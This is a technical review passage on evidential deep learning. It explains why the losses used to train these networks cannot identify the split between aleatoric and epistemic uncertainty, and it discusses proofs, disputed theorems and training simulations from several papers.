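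The assumption can have a large effect. The experiments in *ELVAE* use a prior with γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 1. For the curve in the table above, the formula then gives ν = 0.5, which means 0.67 aleatoric and 1.33 epistemic uncertainty. Changing the prior to ν = 9 and β = 1.8 keeps c = 2, so both priors assign the same probability to every possible value and no observation could favour one over the other. But the formula now gives ν = 6.5, with 1.73 aleatoric and 0.27 epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic share falls from two thirds to about an eighth.

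Meinert and Lavin proposed a simpler rule, 2α = rν, where r is a constant that the user sets for all inputs. For α = 3, r = 1 gives ν = 6 and r = 6 gives ν = 1. The rule makes the user's choice visible, but they acknowledge that it gives up on predicting the absolute scale of the two uncertainties.

Finding the position on the curve requires measuring something that varies along it. Wang shows that an independent measurement of the noise is enough. If the total variance is 2 and the measured noise variance is 1.8, then ν = 1.8/(2 − 1.8) = 9, which also determines β. The known rounding error in Nix and Weigend's laser record served the same purpose.

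### Why more outcomes do not help

With more data, the network can estimate γ, α and c more precisely, but each new outcome adds a likelihood term that is constant along the curve. Even the exact distribution of y at every input would determine only these three quantities.

Measuring the same input repeatedly doesn't help either, if the loss stays the same. If we train an evidential network on the 500 readings of the pebble, each as a separate example with the same input, the best fit has γ = 13 and a total variance close to 2, but ν can be anything. When we applied Bayes' rule, we assumed that all 500 readings shared one mean and one variance, whereas the evidential loss averages over a new mean and variance for each reading. Meinert and Lavin describe this as fitting a single data point per distribution, although neighbouring points influence one another through the network.

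The problem extends beyond the NIG. *A mixture of a normal distribution with random mean and variance* (Ritov, 2024) considers outcomes that each have their own hidden mean and variance, drawn from an unknown distribution that can have almost any shape. With one outcome per hidden mean and variance, this distribution is in general not identifiable, even from an unlimited number of outcomes, but with two it is. The reason is easiest to see for an NIG, where the covariance of two outcomes that share a mean is exactly Var(μ). *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) builds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from such pairs of outcomes.

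Ritov also offers a proof that single outcomes would be enough if the hidden mean had a known bound. This conflicts with Nguyen and Nguyen, who show that identifiability fails whenever the allowed combinations of mean and variance fill a region of the plane, however small. Identifiability can hold if the combinations lie on certain curves, for example when each variance goes with only one mean. Bounding the mean isn't enough, because the allowed combinations still fill a region. They also do so under an NIG, which allows every mean together with every positive variance. The NIG does reduce the ambiguity to a single number per input, whereas a more flexible distribution would leave far more undetermined.

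Estimating the degrees of freedom, 2α, is a milder problem that more data can solve. The degrees of freedom mainly affect the tails of the Student-t, where there are few observations. Meinert and Lavin drew samples from Student-t distributions with known parameters and re-estimated the parameters from each sample, repeating this 200 times for each sample size. The estimated degrees of freedom and scale were biased in small samples, but the bias shrank as the samples grew. An error in α can distort the total variance, but the ratio between its two parts depends only on ν.

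### Why shared weights do not supply the missing information

So far we have assumed that the four outputs can be set freely for each input. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, which considerably restricts the outputs it can produce.

The network needs this restriction even to learn the total. With one outcome per input, a network that could treat every input separately would set γ equal to the observed outcome and make c as small as possible, because this makes the outcome's probability density very large. Shared weights prevent this by forcing nearby inputs to have similar outputs. The network then has to fit several outcomes at once, and their spread determines how large c should be.

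Neighbouring outcomes don't determine ν in the same way. For any trained network, a second network with the same γ, α and c at every input but a different ν, with β adjusted to keep c the same, has the same likelihood on every dataset. The new ν can be any positive function of the input. Requiring it to be smooth excludes some of these functions but leaves many very different ones, and a flexible network can approximate a large number of them.

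A less flexible network may be unable to move along the curve. The likelihood might then have a single best solution, but that solution would depend on the architecture. Suppose α is fixed at 3 and β at 2, and only γ and ν can vary. The aleatoric uncertainty is then 1 everywhere. In a region where the outcomes have a total variance of 2, the best fit is ν = 1, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1. In a second region, where the total variance is 10, the best fit is ν = 1/9, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 9. If the second region simply has noisier outcomes, the network will count this noise as epistemic uncertainty, and more data will only make it do so more consistently. If the designer had instead fixed ν at 1 and let β vary, the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties in the second region would both have been 5.

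Real evidential networks lie between these cases. Their outputs share hidden units, so changing ν at one input usually changes β at that input and ν at others. These links can make one split easier to represent or quicker to reach in training than another. But they come from the network's design, and a designer who doesn't already know how the noise varies has no reason to expect the favored split to be the correct one.

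### Identifiable parameters with an arbitrary meaning

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, set the result for regression beside those for classification and counts. An NIG is an example of a second-order distribution, which means a distribution over outcome distributions. Their Theorem 3.2 asks whether different second-order distributions can give the same distribution of outcomes after averaging. It covers three cases:

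- For NIG distributions over Gaussians, different parameters can give the same outcome distribution. The averaged distributions are Student-t, a more flexible family than the Gaussians.
- For Dirichlet distributions over class probabilities, different parameters can also give the same outcome distribution, and averaging adds no flexibility.
- For Gamma distributions over the rate of a Poisson, different parameters always give different outcome distributions. The averaged distributions are negative binomial, again a more flexible family.

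The proof is to calculate the average in each case. For the NIG, the unregularised loss therefore never has a unique minimiser, because if one set of parameters minimises it, so does every other set on the same equal-likelihood curve. The Dirichlet has a simpler version of the problem. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict each class with probability one half, although they represent very different amounts of evidence.

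Jürgens and colleagues add that for these two families the fit and the regulariser don't conflict, because one can choose the minimiser of the fit that has the smallest penalty. This holds for movement along the curve, but the evidence regulariser also depends on α, which the likelihood constrains, so in practice it can slightly worsen the fit as well as determine the split.

Counts behave differently because a Poisson distribution has only one parameter, its rate, which is both its mean and its variance. Suppose the rate θ has a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Then

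E[y] = a/b, Var(y) = a/b + a/b²

For a Poisson count whose rate θ has a Gamma(a, b) distribution, the aleatoric variance is E[θ] = a/b and the epistemic variance is Var(θ) = a/b². The mean count is also a/b, so it determines the aleatoric part, and any remaining variance must be epistemic. The two parts can't be separated this way for a Gaussian, because its mean doesn't determine its noise variance, and a larger noise variance could explain any excess.

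For counts, the data do determine the split. Jürgens and colleagues argue that its epistemic part is still arbitrary, because training returns whichever Gamma distribution gives the best negative binomial fit. This Gamma need not resemble the reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions an ordinary learner would give if retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size.

Suppose an ambulance station receives an average of 10 calls an hour with a variance of 30, because the rate varies for unrecorded reasons. With unlimited data, the best fit is a = 5 and b = 0.5, which gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and an epistemic uncertainty of 20. The 20 never shrinks, even though the learner knows the distribution of calls exactly. If the calls are instead Poisson with a constant rate of 10, the expected loss is lowest when the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, even for a learner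 with fifty examples, whose estimate of the rate is still rough. In both cases the supposed epistemic uncertainty measures how much more the counts vary than Poisson counts with the same mean, which doesn't depend on how many calls the learner has seen.

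## What can be proved about learning epistemic uncertainty from a loss

The Student-t likelihood does not determine the split between data noise and model uncertainty, and the penalty that Amini and colleagues added pushes the split to an extreme. To find out whether another loss would do better, several groups have studied what a network can learn about its epistemic uncertainty by minimising any loss that compares a second-order distribution with observed outcomes. Their results are mostly negative, though a few of the published theorems are stated more strongly than their proofs support.

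### Averaging before or after scoring

Jürgens and colleagues classify evidential losses by the order in which they apply two operations. Let Q be the network's second-order distribution, θ one candidate outcome distribution drawn from Q (for a Gaussian, a mean μ and variance σ²), and L₁ an ordinary loss such as the negative log-likelihood.

- Inner loss: L₁(y, E[p(y | θ)]). Average the candidates into one prediction, then score it.
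- Outer loss: E[L₁(y, p(y | θ))]. Score each candidate, then average the scores.

Amini and colleagues' loss is an inner loss because it averages the Gaussians into a Student-t before taking the logarithm. Four of the other six regression methods that Jürgens and colleagues list also use an inner loss. The two exceptions are Regression Prior Networks (Malinin and colleagues, 2020), which use a multi-dimensional counterpart of the NIG, and the Natural Posterior Network (Charpentier and colleagues, 2022), which predicts classes, numbers and counts.

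For an NIG, the outer loss also has a closed form:

L_outer = ½ [log 2π + log β − ψ(α) + (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Unlike the Student-t likelihood, it changes along the equal-likelihood curve. These are the three splits from before, with γ = 0, α = 3 and an outcome of 2:

| ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Inner loss | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
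| 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.52 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.52 | 4.30 |
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.52 | 19.50 |

The outer loss varies with the split, but the split that minimises it doesn't depend on the outcome. Moving along the curve towards larger ν lowers the outer loss for every value of y, so the minimum has no epistemic uncertainty. The regularised loss of Amini and colleagues has its minimum at the opposite end, where all the uncertainty is epistemic.

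### Why an outer loss ends in certainty

The reason, which has little to do with Gaussians, is that an outer loss averages the expected loss of each candidate θ at a given input over Q, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Putting all of Q's probability on the best candidate is therefore always optimal. Spreading it over worse candidates raises the loss, however little data the learner has for telling them apart.

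Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved this for classification. Their Theorem 1 uses Jensen's inequality, which for a convex loss gives

L₁(E[θ], y) ≤ E[L₁(θ, y)].

Replacing Q with a point mass at its mean thus never increases the loss. In their coin example, the minimiser is a point mass at 0.7 whether 7 of 10 tosses come up heads or 7,000 of 10,000, so the learner's output represents complete certainty about the probability of heads in both cases.

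Theorem 3.3 of Jürgens and colleagues extends the result to regression and counts, for networks flexible enough to represent any second-order distribution at each input. Their proof has a gap outside classification because it equates an average of candidate distributions with the single distribution that has the average parameters. The two are equal for class probabilities but not for Gaussians, whose average under an NIG is a Student-t. The conclusion still holds provided that a best single candidate exists, because the argument about averages and minima doesn't need that step.

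In the closed form, only the 1/ν term depends on ν, so the loss falls as ν grows, whatever the data. If we hold β/α at the average squared error, the only part that still depends on α is log α − ψ(α), which is positive and shrinks to zero as α grows. Minimizing the loss therefore sends both counts of evidence to infinity. The NIG narrows to a single Gaussian with the right mean and variance, which may predict very well but leaves zero epistemic uncertainty.

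### A prior for every training example

Bayes' rule also solves a minimisation problem, but it avoids this collapse. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showed in 2016 that the posterior is the Q that minimises the outer negative log-likelihood, summed over all the data, plus the KL divergence from Q to the prior. Because the divergence is added only once while the likelihood sum gains a term with each observation, the prior matters less as data accumulate.

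Outer evidential losses add the divergence once per training example, weighted by λ:

E[L₁(y, p(y | θ))] + λ·KL(Q, prior)

The prior's term in the loss now grows as fast as the data's term. Bengs and colleagues point out that the prior's influence therefore doesn't fade as the sample grows, unlike in ordinary Bayesian learning.

What the network converges to instead is known exactly. Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to fitting one fixed target at each input x:

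Q*(θ | x) ∝ prior(θ) · exp((1/λ) · E[log p(y | θ)])

The expectation is over the true distribution of y at x, and the formula does not include the sample size. The target is what Bayes' rule would give after 1/λ imaginary observations that matched the true distribution perfectly.

In the pebble example, with the same prior as before, a true weight of 13 grams and a noise variance of 2, setting λ = 0.02 gives a target with an aleatoric uncertainty of 2.25 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.044. These values exactly match the table's row for 50 readings. They would be right for someone who had taken 50 readings, but a network trained on five million readings would have the same target.

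Many of these methods replace the divergence with a reward for high entropy, which amounts to a flat prior. In the resulting penalised loss for an NIG, the only terms that depend on ν are 1/(2ν) and (λ/2) log ν, and their sum is smallest at ν = 1/λ. At λ = 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty is therefore 1% of the aleatoric at every training input, regardless of how noisy the input is or how many neighbours it has. Ranking those inputs by epistemic uncertainty would give the same order as ranking them by noise.

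This describes a network whose ν is unconstrained. The Natural Posterior Network is constrained because it computes its evidence from an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover each region. If its evidence decreases far from the training data, this is due to that design rather than the loss.

Shen and colleagues showed that several classification objectives with different motivations, including the reverse-KL prior network loss, a variational loss and the Posterior Network loss, lead to the same kind of target. Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss also fits the scheme, with a different likelihood. The same analysis covers Regression Prior Networks and the Natural Posterior Network, but Shen and colleagues state that the objective of Amini and colleagues "cannot be subsumed". They are right, because an inner likelihood with an error-scaled penalty doesn't have the form above.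 They refer to Meinert and colleagues for that objective.

They also tested the prediction on real images. When they trained classifiers on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy improved but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty varied with λ, a training setting that has no effect on the noise in the labels.

### A disputed pair of proofs

Bengs and colleagues had reached similar conclusions two years earlier with a less direct argument. They set two requirements for a loss. First, expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, Q should converge to a point mass at the truth as the sample grows without limit. They show that a large λ violates the second requirement (Theorem 2) and that a small λ violates the first, because the minimiser is still a point mass (Theorem 3).

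Shen and colleagues object that both proofs set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0, when it is −∞. They are right, so a point mass incurs an infinite penalty for any positive λ, and Theorem 3 is false as stated. Theorem 2 becomes stronger, because every positive λ leaves some uncertainty that never disappears. Theorem 1 is unaffected because it has no penalty.

The simulation in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* doesn't settle the matter either. For a fair coin with λ = 1, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. A per-example penalty should have kept it nearly constant. The published values also depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 8.19 bits. This pattern results from adding the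 penalty once to the whole sum, as in Bayes' rule, so the simulation shows ordinary Bayesian shrinkage, which is close to the opposite of what the theorems describe.

One could restore the shrinkage by making λ smaller as the dataset grows. For the pebble, λ = 1/n would reproduce the Bayesian answer after n readings. Bengs and colleagues object that the uncertainty would then again be under external control. In regression, choosing λ this way is also difficult because the relevant n is unknown and differs from input to input.

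### No loss on single outcomes rewards an honest split

The failures described so far concern particular losses. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a result about all such losses. They borrowed the idea of a proper scoring rule from weather forecasting and statistics. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can't improve their expected score by announcing any other number. Under a strictly proper rule, any other number makes their expected score worse. The negative log-likelihood is strictly proper, which is why networks can learn probabilities from outcomes alone.

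For second-order predictions, suppose that the learner's actual belief is Q and that it reports Q̂. The expected loss under its own belief is

S(Q̂, Q) = E over p from Q of E over y from p of L₂(Q̂, y)

The loss L₂ is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(Q̂, Q) for every report Q̂, and strictly proper if equality holds only for Q̂ = Q.

Strict properness is impossible. Drawing p from Q and then y from p is the same as drawing y from the averaged distribution, so S depends on the belief Q only through the outcomes Q predicts. Two learners whose beliefs are the top and bottom rows of the table above predict the same Student-t, so every report has the same expected loss for both. A strictly proper loss would need the best report to be 90% aleatoric for the first learner and 90% epistemic for the second, but any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

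This covers every loss that compares an NIG with one outcome at a time, including losses with penalties, as long as the expected losses are finite. It relies on a property that Bengs and colleagues prove in their appendix, that S is linear in Q. It doesn't apply to Gamma distributions over Poisson rates, because different Gammas predict different distributions of outcomes. It also doesn't apply to a loss computed from two outcomes generated by the same hidden mean and variance.

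Their own theorem for regression is instead meant to rule out even weak properness, under either of two conditions. One condition is that the loss is almost continuous and ranks predictions solely by how close their mean is to the outcome. The theorem is too strong here, because the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted mean meets this condition and is still proper. No report has a lower expected squared error than one with the right mean. The squared error isn't strictly proper, since it ignores everything else about Q. The plain Student-t likelihood is also proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report achieves the lowest expected loss, but so does every other report on the same equal-likelihood curve.

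The other condition concerns losses that penalize certainty, and the argument for it is sound. The condition requires some point mass that does worse than a more spread-out report for almost every outcome near its mean, and worse on average for outcomes further away. Bengs and colleagues show that the loss of Amini and colleagues meets this condition. A learner that knows the Gaussian exactly would report ν = ∞. The penalty λ|y − γ|(2ν + α) is then infinite unless the outcome equals the mean, so the learner gets a lower expected loss by reporting little evidence, and the full loss isn't even weakly proper.

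The conference version of *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* states that its results "do not completely exclude existence" of a suitable loss. The short argument does exclude a strictly proper one. Shen and colleagues point out a different limitation, which is that a network can learn a second-order distribution by minimising a KL divergence if a target distribution is already available, such as the predictions of an ensemble. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ensemble supplies information that single outcomes lack. Shen and colleagues also count the standard evidential losses as exceptions. This is less convincing, because those losses still compare Q with one outcome at a time, so the theorem's setting includes them.

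Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a sample of Gaussians, which one would need to observe to learn a distribution over Gaussians in the ordinary way. No such sample can exist because each input is supposed to have only one true Gaussian. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

### The reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues disagree about the last step, or at least try a frequentist alternative. Their standard is the reference distribution from the previous section, q_N(θ | x), which is the probability of obtaining θ at x after training an ordinary, first-order learner on a random dataset of size N.

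For the pebble, the estimated weight is the average of N readings, and its variance across sets of readings is 2/N. That is 0.04 for 50 readings and 0.004 for 500, close to the variances from Bayes' rule with the vague prior. There is no such formula for a neural network, but anyone who can generate fresh data can retrain the network on many new datasets and measure how much its predictions vary. This is rarely possible with real data, so the reference distribution is mainly useful as a standard of comparison in simulations.

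Theorem 3.4 compares this standard with the result of regularised training. It covers inner and outer losses whose penalty is the KL divergence to a fixed distribution, summed over the training examples, or equivalently a reward for entropy. The proof uses the standard result that minimising the fit term plus λ times a penalty R gives the same solution as minimising the fit term subject to R ≤ t, where the threshold t depends on λ. Since R is large when the network predicts little uncertainty, λ sets the total amount of epistemic uncertainty over the training set, which Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty budget".

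The constraint sets a minimum on the uncertainty, although it has been described as a budget that the network can't exceed. For an outer loss the distinction hardly matters, because fitting reduces the uncertainty to that minimum. The total is then set by λ, and the network controls only how it is distributed.

Theorem 3.4 is formally quite weak. It establishes that, for any data-generating process, the learned distribution differs from the reference for *some* λ and *some* input. This does not rule out a carefully chosen λ that makes the two match at every input. For the outer loss with an entropy reward, the formula ν = 1/λ shows that one λ cannot always do so. In the earlier example, two inputs have a noise variance of 4, but one has 5,000 training examples around it and the other has five. If each group shares one mean, the reference variances of the mean are 4/5,000 and 4/5, which correspond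 to ν = 5,000 and ν = 5. A flexible network has the same optimal ν at both inputs, so no single λ can match both.

The inner loss fails differently. With an NIG, the fit is the same everywhere on the equal-likelihood curve, so the entropy reward alone determines the point. The entropy of an NIG contains the terms (3/2) log β − ½ log ν, and on the curve their sum is largest at ν = 2, whatever the values of γ, α, c and λ. Exactly a third of the total variance is then epistemic at every training input. This share also depends on whether the noise is written as a variance or a standard deviation, which it shouldn't. Differential entropy depends on the choice of coordinates, and if we calculate it for (μ, σ) instead of (μ, σ²), the maximum moves to ν = 1 and the epistemic share becomes a half.

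The theorem does not cover the penalty of Amini and colleagues, because Jürgens and colleagues analyse only divergences from a fixed distribution and label that penalty "specific" in their overview. The penalty is still equivalent to a constraint, but the constraint limits Σ|y − γ|(2ν + α), the evidence weighted by error, rather than the entropy of Q. It therefore allows enormous evidence wherever the predictions are accurate. The earlier algebra is enough to show that the penalty misses the reference distribution, because the minimum makes all the variance epistemic, while the reference distribution for a learnable relation narrows as N grows.

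### Redundant weights and redundant evidence

Non-identifiability is not always a problem. A neural network's weights are never identifiable, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives a different set of weights that computes the same function. Users don't consider this a defect because they care about the predictions, which are the same for every equivalent set of weights.

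An example in an appendix by Jürgens and colleagues shows where the analogy fails. In a classifier whose outputs are exponentials, the probability of each class is its output divided by the sum of the outputs. Subtracting the same vector from every class's weights multiplies all outputs at a given input by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. In an ordinary classifier this redundancy is harmless, and statisticians often remove it by fixing one class's weights at zero.

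An evidential classifier treats the same outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet, so their common factor determines the amount of evidence, as it did for (1, 1) and (100, 100). Fixing one output would remove the redundancy, but as Jürgens and colleagues note, it would also fix the epistemic uncertainty at a predefined level. Evidential regression has the same problem with ν. Redundant weights are harmless when all the equivalent solutions give the same value for the quantity being reported, but here they give different values.

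### What should epistemic uncertainty mean?

These results show that certain losses don't produce certain distributions. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the distributions were for, and the critics are fairly cautious on this point. Bengs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there is no "ground truth" epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the learner's assumptions, and a learner who considers a wider range of possible relations will be less certain after seeing the same data. Jürgens and colleagues likewise call their standard pragmatic and say that the reference distribution should not necessarily be treated as the truth, since it changes with the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

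A Bayesian could reject the reference distribution and argue that our uncertainty should depend on the dataset we have, not on datasets we might have had. But Bayesian answers depend on a prior, so they are not objective either. After one weighing of the pebble, a prior with ν = 1 gave a ratio of two to one, and a prior with ν = 9 gave ten to one.

The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. After 500 weighings the two priors nearly agree, giving ν = 501 and ν = 509. Bayesians and frequentists differ over how to express ignorance, but both expect it to shrink when relevant data arrive. The outer losses with a constant λ don't meet even this much weaker requirement, and neither does the minimum of the loss of Amini and colleagues. One can therefore accept that everything depends on assumptions, reject the reference distribution, and still consider this a serious problem.

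A better defence is that many applications only need a ranking. To flag unfamiliar inputs or choose which examples to label next, it's enough that the epistemic uncertainty is higher where the model knows less. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains why evidential methods do well on such tasks. Shen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 consistently improved the detection of unfamiliar images, even though it kept lowering the uncertainty values for familiar ones. They conclude that the methods work for detecting unusual inputs but not for measuring uncertainty.

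The theorems don't rule out a useful ranking of inputs, but they don't guarantee one, because the likelihood allows ν to be almost any function of the input, and a different function can reverse the order of two inputs. Some users now accept this limitation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, acknowledges that in theory its training doesn't converge to an appropriate shape for the epistemic distribution, but uses evidential learning as a heuristic.

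Other recent work doubts that two categories are enough. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete", distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- the model class may not contain the true relation
- regularisation and limited data may bias the fit
- another dataset would have given another fit
- another random start would have done so too
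- the new input may come from a different population

The complaint also applies to ensembles and Bayesian networks, which measure epistemic uncertainty by how much plausible models differ. If all the models are wrong in the same way, they don't differ, and the shared error ends up in the aleatoric estimate, as it did in Nix and Weigend's network. The reference distribution has the same problem. A learner that underestimates every price by the same amount on every dataset has a narrow reference distribution, so a network that matched it perfectly would have low epistemic uncertainty even though its predictions were wrong. Jiménez and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the common definitions of the two uncertainties can contradict each other.

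Even with the right second-order distribution, one would still have to choose a number to summarise it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning: One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) treats total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as measures that someone must specify. The choice can change which predictions rank as more uncertain. Amini and colleagues use the variance of μ, while Regression Prior Networks use mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates. Suppose two houses have the same ν and α, but the second house's price is on a scale ten times larger, so its β is a hundred times larger. The second prediction then has a hundred times as much epistemic uncertainty by variance, but the same amount by mutual information, because changing the scale shifts both entropies equally.

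## Simulations of training: what chooses the split

Amini and colleagues must have stopped training their networks well short of the minimum of the loss, so the split they reported depends on where they stopped. Meinert and colleagues investigated this by repeating the cubic experiment and tracking the outputs throughout training.

### Repeating the cubic experiment

They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly between −4 and 4 and set each outcome to x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained a small network with λ = 0.01 for 500 passes through the data, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They repeated this 50 times from different random starting weights. The runs varied somewhat but reproduced the original picture, with high epistemic uncertainty from −7 to −4 and from 4 to 7, where there was no training data.

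The networks learned the curve faster at some inputs than at others. A network whose raw outputs are all zero predicts 0 for every input, which is right at x = 0 but wrong by 64 at x = 4. The table shows the slope of the loss with respect to ν at these two inputs before training, assuming the outcome at x = 0 includes 3 units of noise. Gradient descent lowers ν where the slope is positive.

| Slope of the loss with respect to ν | x = 0, error of 3 | x = 4, error of 64 |
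|---|---|---|
| From the likelihood | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| From the penalty | 0.06 | 1.28 |
| Total | 0.99 | 2.72 |

The likelihood's slope levels off as errors grow, but the penalty's slope grows in proportion to the error, so the penalty weakens as the predictions improve. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first few epochs largely determine how small ν eventually becomes. They concluded that the epistemic uncertainty is a proxy for how quickly the network learned each part of the curve.

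A simplified calculation shows how this works. When ν is small, it is close to eᶻ, where z is the raw output behind it. If we count only the penalty, one step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes z by −2ηλ|y − γ|ν. This raises 1/ν by about 2ηλ|y − γ|, so after many steps

1/ν ≈ 1/ν₀ + 2ηλ × (sum of the absolute errors so far),

where ν₀ is the starting value. Since 1/ν is the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, this ratio is a running total of past errors. The formula is not exact for the actual runs, because Adam takes different steps and the likelihood also moves ν. But it explains why the parts of the curve that took longest to learn end up with the highest ratio.

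Learning speed partly reflects the amount of data. A region with more examples contributes more to each epoch, so the network usually fits it sooner, and Meinert and colleagues suggest that future methods could use this. But speed also depends on the shape of the curve. In the cubic experiment, the largest early errors are at −4 and 4, next to where the data end. The penalty never acts outside the range of the data, so the high epistemic uncertainty there probably continues the trend at the edges. A curve that was hardest to learn in the middle of plentiful data could produce the opposite pattern.

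Meinert and Lavin had already objected that a network trained on one range and tested on a wider one cannot detect that its epistemic uncertainty should rise. They instead varied the density of the data, placing 300 noisy points around a circle with few on one side. They used their own loss, which ties ν to α and has no penalty. Across 100 networks, the evidence fell significantly where the points were sparse, though not in every network. With enough additional data, the evidence was high everywhere. This is a better test of whether evidence depends on the density of the data, but their loss differs too much from the original for the result to support the original method.

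### Why ν stops falling

These pictures depend on the likelihood as well as the penalty. When Meinert and colleagues added λ|y − γ|ν to the loss of models whose likelihood does not contain ν, the optimiser quickly reduced ν to zero, within machine precision, even when λ was very small. In evidential regression, ν falls more slowly because it also affects the width of the Student-t, w = √(c/α).

At first the errors are large, and training widens the distribution by lowering ν and raising β. Once the prediction has improved, the distribution is too wide. Raising ν or lowering β would narrow it, but the penalty pushes ν down, more strongly for larger λ. Much of the narrowing therefore has to come from a lower β, which also lowers the noise estimate.

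When w reaches about 3, the likelihood can barely improve further, and the network is on the equal-likelihood curve, which Meinert and colleagues call the "valley". After that, only the penalty changes ν. With a noise standard deviation of 3 and an accurate prediction, the penalty's average slope is 0.048, compared with a total slope of 2.72 at x = 4 before training.

The softplus function slows the fall further. A small change in the raw output changes ν by 1 − e^(−ν) times as much, which is about 0.03 times when ν is 0.03. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw output is then about 0.0014, roughly a thousandth of its starting value at x = 4. Meinert and colleagues add that the valley is curved, so optimisers taking straight steps overshoot it and build up little momentum. The loss still falls towards ν = 0, but so slowly that training ends long before ν gets there.

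Starting weights can also put a network in a region where the gradients almost vanish. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) did this deliberately on the same cubic task by giving the last layer a large negative bias.

### Estimated noise of 0.7 where the truth is 3

The noise in this experiment has a standard deviation of 3 at every input. Meinert and colleagues used the usual formula, √(β/(α − 1)), and obtained an aleatoric uncertainty that peaks at about 0.7. But the width w is close to 3.

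With α = 2 and w = 3, an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.7 requires ν ≈ 0.03, which makes the epistemic uncertainty about 4.2. Even at the peak, then, the network attributes about 97% of the variance to model uncertainty, although it was trained on 1,000 points from a simple curve and fits it well.

Amini and colleagues reported accurate aleatoric uncertainty on the same curve, but they used a learning rate ten times higher, trained for 5,000 iterations, and may have used noise with a smaller variance. Neither paper isolates the cause of the disagreement. If the difference in training schedule is enough to explain it, that would be evidence that the schedule affects the split.

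The value of α is also wrong. It should be large, because fitting Gaussian noise closely takes many degrees of freedom, but it settled near 2 throughout the training range. With the correct mean, the penalty pushes α down with an average slope of 0.024. At α = 2, the likelihood pushes it up with a slope of only 0.021, because a Student-t with four degrees of freedom already fits Gaussian data fairly well. The two slopes balance at α ≈ 1.9, close to the value Meinert and colleagues observed.

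So α, unlike ν, probably reached its optimum, but that optimum depends on λ and on the units of the outcome. Dividing every outcome by ten would make the penalty's gradient with respect to α ten times smaller and leave the likelihood's gradient unchanged. α would then settle between 4 and 5.

A low α also distorts the total uncertainty. The Student-t distribution with α = 2 that best fits this noise has a width of about 2.5, so w is slightly off as an estimate of the standard deviation, as Meinert and colleagues noted. The distribution's variance is 12.4, compared with a true variance of 9, but its expected negative log-likelihood is only 0.026 worse than that of the true Gaussian. A network can therefore score well on this measure while overestimating the total variance by more than a third.

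### How noise enters the epistemic estimate

Once the network has learned the correct mean, its remaining errors are pure noise. The average absolute value of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The penalty's slope with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|, so on average it is

2λσ√(2/π) ≈ 1.6λσ.

This pressure lowers ν, and with it the evidence the network outputs, in proportion to the noise. It persists no matter how well the network fits the curve. In the running total above, early mistakes contribute large errors for a while, but noise adds a little at every training step. Longer training should therefore make the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty depend more on noise and less on how hard the curve was to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked Amini and colleagues about both noise and longer training, and this calculation suggests that the concerns were justified.

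More data does not help either. The full loss sums the penalties of all examples, so a region with 5,000 examples puts a thousand times as much downward pressure on ν as an equally noisy region with five. While the network is still learning, the extra examples also help it fit the region sooner, which keeps ν high. But once it has fitted both regions, ν should fall faster in the one with more data, even though evidence is supposed to grow with more data. Shared weights and Adam's rescaling would weaken this effect, and the 500-epoch runs don't show how strong it would become.

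Meinert and colleagues tested the effect of noise with a curve they called a binary pulse. The true curve is 0 everywhere except in a pulse 0.005 wide around x = 0.5, where it is 1. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 5 of the 1,000 training points fall on the pulse. The noise variance is 0.0001 to the left of x = 0.5 and 0.01 to the right (standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1), so the pressure on ν is ten times stronger on the right.

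The network smoothed over the pulse, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and similar on both sides. With the original loss, it was uneven because it included some of the noise on one side. The derivation predicts this, but the evidence is a plot of averaged runs with no reference value for the epistemic uncertainty.

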